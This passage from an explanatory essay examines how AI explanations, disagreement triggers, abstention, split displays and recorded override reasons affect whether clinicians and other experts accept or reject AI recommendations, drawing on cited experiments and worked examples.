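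It also helps if bad recommendations come with visibly bad explanations. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, then sorted the cases by whether the explanation's quality matched the advice's. A match was a sound explanation for a right suggestion or a faulty one for a wrong suggestion. In matched cases, people who saw both a heat map and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither. In mismatched cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Sound explanations of wrong suggestions were especially harmful in writing, making people about 10 points more likely to agree with the error than if they had seen no explanation.

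A doctor treating a patient can't know which kind of case she has, so she benefits only if the two kinds of quality go together often enough in the system she uses. The researchers chose their cases to include good and bad explanations in roughly equal numbers, so their results don't show how often that happens in practice. The doctor also has to recognise a bad explanation as a reason for doubt. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians still followed a biased model's predictions when its heat maps were plainly bad.

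Combining a heat map with text may make that easier, since a reader can compare the two. If the text describes fluid at the base of the right lung but the heat map highlights the left shoulder, something is wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that the combination was significantly better than either kind of explanation alone, but only in the matching cases.

Explanations may also help experts when the system gives a recommendation with low confidence. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which experts benefited from explanations of such recommendations, while non-experts did not. This makes sense, because an expert who sees a low confidence score has reason to think her own judgement might be better, and she has the knowledge to use the other information on the screen. However, this is a single result, and it doesn't cover recommendations that a system makes confidently and gets wrong.

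Explanations can help more where experts reject too much good advice. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (2025), doctors received accurate risk ratings without explanations and still misjudged about 29% of the cases. Their comments suggest that they wanted reasons when the rating differed from their own estimate, but nobody tested whether reasons would have changed their minds. The otology professors, the factory workers and both groups of radiologists also rejected some correct recommendations. In the experiments where explanations raised experts' accuracy, most of the gain came from experts accepting more correct recommendations.

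## How to design explanations for experts who disagree

A developer who wants to help the emergency physician has to decide when to show her an explanation, what to include in it, whether the system should give a recommendation for every patient, and what she has to record when she overrules the system. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on lay people.

### When to show the explanation

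The screen can show an explanation for every patient, only when the physician asks for it, or only when her recorded answer differs from the system's. If it always appears, she soon has reason to skip it, because in 74 of 100 cases it explains an answer she had already reached. If she has to ask, she avoids that unneeded reading, but even a little effort deters people, and she may dismiss a recommendation that looks very wrong without asking for the explanation.

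A trigger based on disagreement would open the explanation in those cases too. Xu and colleagues propose a version of this for clinicians. The system would give a concise rationale in routine cases and show more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from its own. For the man with the fever and cough, conflicting features might be his raised lactate, which suggests danger, and his normal blood pressure, which doesn't.

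The experiment did not test this proposal, but its results are relevant. The physicians' initial diagnoses were so rarely right that they probably disagreed with the system about nine times out of ten. Showing similar images only after a disagreement would therefore have shown them in nearly all the cases where one group of physicians saw them. That group did no better than physicians who saw only the diagnosis and a confidence score. This suggests that similar images may not help experts who disagree, but all of these images illustrated the system's own diagnosis, and showing conflicting features might work better.

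A trigger doesn't always save time either. With one, the emergency physician would see about three-quarters fewer explanations, but the physicians in this experiment would have seen almost as many as without it.

A trigger also requires the physician to enter her answer before she sees the system's. Answering first made no detectable difference to physicians' final accuracy, so the main drawback is the time it takes to enter an answer. A physician who finds the explanations tiresome could also learn to avoid them by entering whatever she expects the system to recommend. Outside yes-or-no questions, the developer has to decide what counts as a disagreement. If a physician lists three possible diagnoses and the system's is her second, or if she plans 400 ml of fluid and the system recommends 500, it isn't obvious that she needs an explanation.

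Xu and colleagues also suggest that the system could call for a second human opinion when its recommendation substantially changes someone's first assessment. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the physician would instead consult a colleague whenever the system contradicts her. Suppose she accepts 90% of the right recommendations she disagrees with and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patients, she would disagree with the system on 26 and switch to its recommendation for 19. Xu and colleagues' approach would require a second opinion on only those 19. The colleague could catch the three or so cases in which she gave up a right answer, but wouldn't review the two in which she wrongly kept her own.

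### Errors that the physician and the system share

The main objection to a disagreement trigger is that it does nothing when the physician and the system make the same mistake. In the example with two possible answers, this happens in 2% of cases if their errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a faint shadow on a poor X-ray is hard for both to read, and many systems learn from physicians' diagnoses. In the table, the physician is always right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, and only the overlap between their errors varies.

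| Both wrong | Disagreements | System's errors that cause a disagreement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 6% | 18% | 4 of 10 | 94% |
| 10% (system errs only where she does) | 10% | 0 of 10 | 90% |

In the middle row, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.33, yet the trigger misses more than half of the system's mistakes. Disagreements also become rarer as the errors overlap more, and a hospital might take this as a sign that the system and its staff were doing well.

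One remedy is to show explanations in a random sample of the cases where the physician and the system agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74 of every 100 patients and are both wrong about 2 of those. A physician who read explanations for one in ten of the agreed cases would then encounter a shared error about once every 500 patients, after reading 37 explanations. She might still miss it, because an explanation of the system's answer gives her reasons for what she already believes. Evidence against the shared answer would be more useful, and so would a second opinion from a colleague who has seen neither answer.

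Random checks are better for measuring the problem than for correcting individual mistakes. Suppose the hospital picks 300 agreed cases at random and uses later test results to identify the wrong answers. It should find about 8 shared errors if the true rate is the 2% in the first row, and about 22 if it is the 6% in the second. A sample of this size is enough to tell the two situations apart and show whether a disagreement trigger misses most of the system's errors.

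The hospital could correct more mistakes by focusing its checks on cases where the system agrees with the physician but reports low confidence, or where the patient is unlike those in its training data. If the fifth of agreed cases with the lowest confidence contained half of the shared errors, checking those cases would find one error in about 15 cases instead of one in 37. This would not help with mistakes that the physician and the system both make confidently, so some random checks would still be worthwhile.

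### What to say about the expert's own answer

When the explanation does open, the physician wants to know why the system rejected her answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing an explanation that addresses this. Its 628 participants were American crowd workers, not experts. They chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggested pilates.

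The AI scored each exercise on intensity, goals and how well it matched the person's preferences, using weights based on a kinesiologist's choices. A program made each contrastive explanation by comparing two exercises point by point, as in the loan example, and a language model put the differences into words. According to Natalie's explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but flexibility was the reason for choosing pilates.

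One group saw ordinary reasons for each suggestion. Another saw the suggestion contrasted with the answer that a second model predicted most people would give. A third group entered their own answer first, then saw a contrast with it if the AI disagreed, or ordinary reasons if the AI agreed. This design is very close to a disagreement trigger. Another group, not in the table, saw the suggestion contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise. Everyone also did five tasks without AI before and after the AI-assisted ones.

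| | Right answers during the main task | Followed wrong suggestions | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary reasons | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Contrasting the AI's suggestion with people's own answers did not help them reject wrong suggestions. Compared with people who saw ordinary reasons, they also felt less competent and less connected to the AI. In earlier studies, people who committed to an answer first followed wrong advice less often. Buçinca and colleagues think the contrasts may have cancelled this benefit by telling people directly why their own choice was worse. That would fit the sceptics' view, but the experiment can't confirm this explanation because no group committed to an answer first and then saw only ordinary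 reasons.

Shared errors may be another reason. To make the AI's wrong suggestions plausible, the researchers used the exercise that their model of lay people ranked highest. Participants in the third group must therefore sometimes have entered the same wrong answer themselves, and the screen then gave them reasons for it. The 59% includes these people as well as those who switched, so it is not s0. The researchers could calculate s0 separately because they recorded that group's first answers.

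People who had seen the contrast with a predicted answer learned more, doing significantly better afterwards than people who had seen ordinary reasons. This could matter for trainees, but Buçinca and colleagues don't know whether experts would learn in the same way. They cite research in which clinicians preferred a system to explain why its choice differed from established guidelines. This comparison can be made without recording the physician's answer, but it would be less useful to a physician who had already departed from the guidelines for a good reason.

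People may want to know different things when a system surprises them. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 participants the outputs of a program that sorted texts into categories. Some explanations gave reasons for the chosen category, while contrastive explanations gave reasons for choosing it over another. The first kind suited outputs that people expected. Neither kind suited unexpected outputs, although the contrastive explanations seemed to contain some of what people needed.

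*The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), a follow-up with online participants, found that most people wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations. When it didn't, preferences were split, though those who answered in their own words slightly favoured a description of how the system worked internally. These results support showing a very short rationale, or none, when the expert and the system agree, but give much less guidance about what to show when they disagree. The participants were also judging a text classifier, not work they had trained for. Riveiro also leads a project with planned case studies with clinicians and teachers, according to Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*.

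The right contrast also depends on the user's goal. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues found that people particularly valued contrastive explanations that described how to change a predicted outcome. These explanations would suit the bakery owner, who wants the loan, better than the analyst, who wants to know whether refusing it is a mistake.

An explanation could respond to the expert's reasons as well as her answer. Suppose the physician enters "low risk" and marks the man's normal blood pressure as her main reason. The system could then show how often patients with normal blood pressure and a raised lactate got worse. She could check that figure against what she knows, whereas a general defence of the high rating might not mention blood pressure. But entering reasons takes longer, and none of these experiments tested this design.

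### Should the system always give advice?

A system can also leave some cases to the expert by giving no recommendation, which is called "abstention". Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They always chose first and could then change their answer.

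One group got advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers picked those two at random, so the missing advice did not reflect the AI's uncertainty. On the last two decisions, everyone got a recommendation that differed from their first choice, so the acceptance rate measures how often people switched.

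The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, not finance professionals. They accepted 38.2% of the final recommendations with constant advice and 53.3% with abstention. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though this could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted 57% of recommendations early in the session and 41% later. With abstention, the figures were 61% and 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of weighing so much advice. Self-rated experts reported less effort with abstention (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), but in the researchers' analysis, the lower effort accounts for only 2.3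 percentage points of a rise of about 15.

Irritation could explain some of the rest. In place of the missing advice, people in the other group got two recommendations to choose a particular alternative, even if their own choice was just as good. Confident people may have grown tired of being contradicted for no benefit. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had so few self-rated experts that they could easily have missed one.

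The study has two larger limits for designers of professional tools. All the advice was correct, so we can't tell whether abstention also makes people accept more wrong advice. The effect also depended on how skilled participants thought they were, not on how often they were right. Experienced physicians tend to be confident too, so they might react the same way, but they have knowledge these participants lacked.

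A real system would withhold its lowest-confidence recommendations. Suppose the emergency system does this for 10 of every 100 patients, and would have been right about only six of those 10. If the physician is right about 80% of these patients, as she is about the others, disagreements fall from 26 to about 22. The system is right in 78% of them instead of 69%, so each disagreement deserves more of her attention.

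However, her accuracy hardly changes. If she accepts 90% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones when she disagrees, the system's abstentions prevent 1.3 mistakes per 100 patients but also prevent 1.1 corrections. Any larger benefit would have to come from her taking the remaining recommendations more seriously, which the experiment suggests might happen. If she also has difficulty with the cases where the system is uncertain, an uncertain recommendation might help her more than none.

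### Should the screen split advice by source?

A split display would show the emergency physician the overall verdict and separate verdicts based on the X-ray, the blood results and the vital signs. If the blood results suggest high risk and the X-ray suggests low risk, a physician who doubts the blood sample knows which verdict to discount. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI system's image findings more readily than its synthesis of them, because they preferred evidence they could weigh.

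Their own experiment with used cars is less encouraging. They balanced the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts on the photographs and the technical data agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the overall verdict was right.

| | Followed right advice: overall verdict only | Followed right advice: separate verdicts too | Overruled wrong advice: overall verdict only | Overruled wrong advice: separate verdicts too |
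|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and data agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and data conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the AI verdicts agreed, people took this as confirmation and let more errors through. When the verdicts conflicted, people behaved as if they hadn't seen any. All the verdicts came from separate requests to one language model, GPT-5.1, so two verdicts could easily contain the same mistake. A physician would face the same problem if one model read both the X-ray and the blood results.

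The researchers excluded car dealers and appraisers. Participants never learned whether their judgements were right, so they couldn't learn what a conflict between sources meant. Those who knew more about cars were more likely to overrule wrong advice, which gives some reason to expect experts to use a split display better. Conflicts between sources weren't a sign of error in this experiment, but they may be in a hospital.

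Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and telling users how reliable the system is in such cases. They tested none of these ideas. Under the first, users would soon learn that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown, and could find that as reassuring as seeing them agree. A hospital would do better to check first how often its system is wrong when the verdicts agree and when they conflict. If the error rate doubles when they conflict, the hospital can tell users that on the screen. If the rate is the same, showing the separate verdicts mainly gives users another reason to feel confident.

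Splitting an explanation by source can also mislead when the sources matter in combination. A slightly raised lactate and a faint shadow on the lung might each suggest low risk on their own but high risk together. The physician would see two low verdicts and a high overall one, and might reject a correct recommendation because it seemed to contradict the evidence behind it.

### Recording why the expert overruled the system

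Many professionals already have to justify their decisions in writing, and the interface could prompt physicians for a reason whenever they overrule the system. If a hospital added later outcomes to these records, it would see whether its staff corrected more errors than they introduced by overruling the system. In Mishra and colleagues' study, people overruled right advice in 20.8% of all judgements and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. The reasons could also expose a fault in the system, for instance if 12 physicians in a month wrote that it had used an outdated blood result.

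The time a physician spends giving reasons depends on how often she overrules the system and how much she has to write. Suppose each reason takes 30 seconds and she sees 40 patients in a shift. If she accepts 90% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones when they disagree, she overrules the system two or three times and spends little more than a minute on reasons. If she instead accepts 34% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, she overrules it about seven times and spends almost four minutes. Writing two minutes of free text for each of those seven or so reasons would take her about 15 minutes.

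Requiring a reason only for overruling the system can also change the decision, because following the system then takes less effort. The table shows the results if the extra effort of giving a reason leads the physician to drop a quarter of her correct overrules and a quarter of her incorrect ones.

| When she disagrees, she accepts | Overrules per 100 patients | Of these, justified | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
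|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right and 40% of wrong recommendations | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| 34% of right and 20% of wrong recommendations | 18.3 | 6.4 | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Requiring physicians to give a reason when they overrule the system harms those who overrule well. It helps those who overrule badly, but only by making them defer more to a system that is more accurate than they are. Asking for a reason after every disagreement, whether or not the physician switches to the system's recommendation, would avoid favouring either choice. At 30 seconds each, the ten or so disagreements in a shift would take about five minutes.

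Choosing from a short list of reasons for disagreeing is quicker than writing free text, and the answers are easier to count. The list might include an error in the data, information the system lacked, a different view of the risks, and the patient's wishes. But a busy physician may pick the first item every time, and the developer learns little about what went wrong from a ready-made reason. The physician may also worry that a court could later use her written reasons as evidence that she rejected correct advice.

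Some professionals overrule a system even when doing so takes more effort. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline often declined "mandatory" investigations, although they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. But nobody compared these decisions with what staff would have done without the approval rule. Neither the Allegheny study nor any of the experiments above measured how much effort written reasons take or whether they improve decisions.

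### One disagreement, screen by screen

The steps below show one way to combine these choices for the man with the fever and cough. A step counts as tested if researchers have tried it on professionals, as inferred if it rests on related evidence, and as untested otherwise.

1. The physician examines the man and enters "low risk, send home" before she sees the system's answer. *Tested:* physicians who answered first ended up about as accurate as those who didn't, but the later steps need her answer.
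2. The screen shows "high risk, 82%" with no reasons yet. *Tested:* in several experiments, a recommendation alone made physicians more accurate.
3. Because the answers differ, a panel of evidence opens without a click. If they had matched, she would have seen a single line, except in a few cases chosen for checking. *Untested:* Xu and colleagues proposed the trigger but did not try it.
4. The panel lists the raised lactate and fast breathing as evidence for high risk and the normal blood pressure as evidence for low risk. *Inferred:* in some experiments, lay people rejected more wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides. The panel does not add an argument against her answer, since that didn't help Buçinca and colleagues' participants to reject wrong suggestions.
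5. Beside the lactate, the panel gives the times when a nurse took the blood and when the laboratory tested it, 65 minutes apart. *Inferred:* staff at the HIV clinic wanted to know how old the data were, and explanations helped most in the factory, where workers could check them at a glance.
6. The panel offers to order a new lactate test and to postpone the decision for two hours. She accepts both. *Inferred:* intensive-care clinicians often gather more evidence before they decide, but researchers haven't measured whether a screen that suggests it improves decisions.
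7. The new lactate is 1.4, which is normal, and the man's breathing has slowed. The system still rates him high risk, now with 58% confidence. She sends him home and picks "new information" from a list of reasons, which would also have appeared if she had admitted him. *Untested:* the list might teach the hospital something about its system, or it might only add a click.
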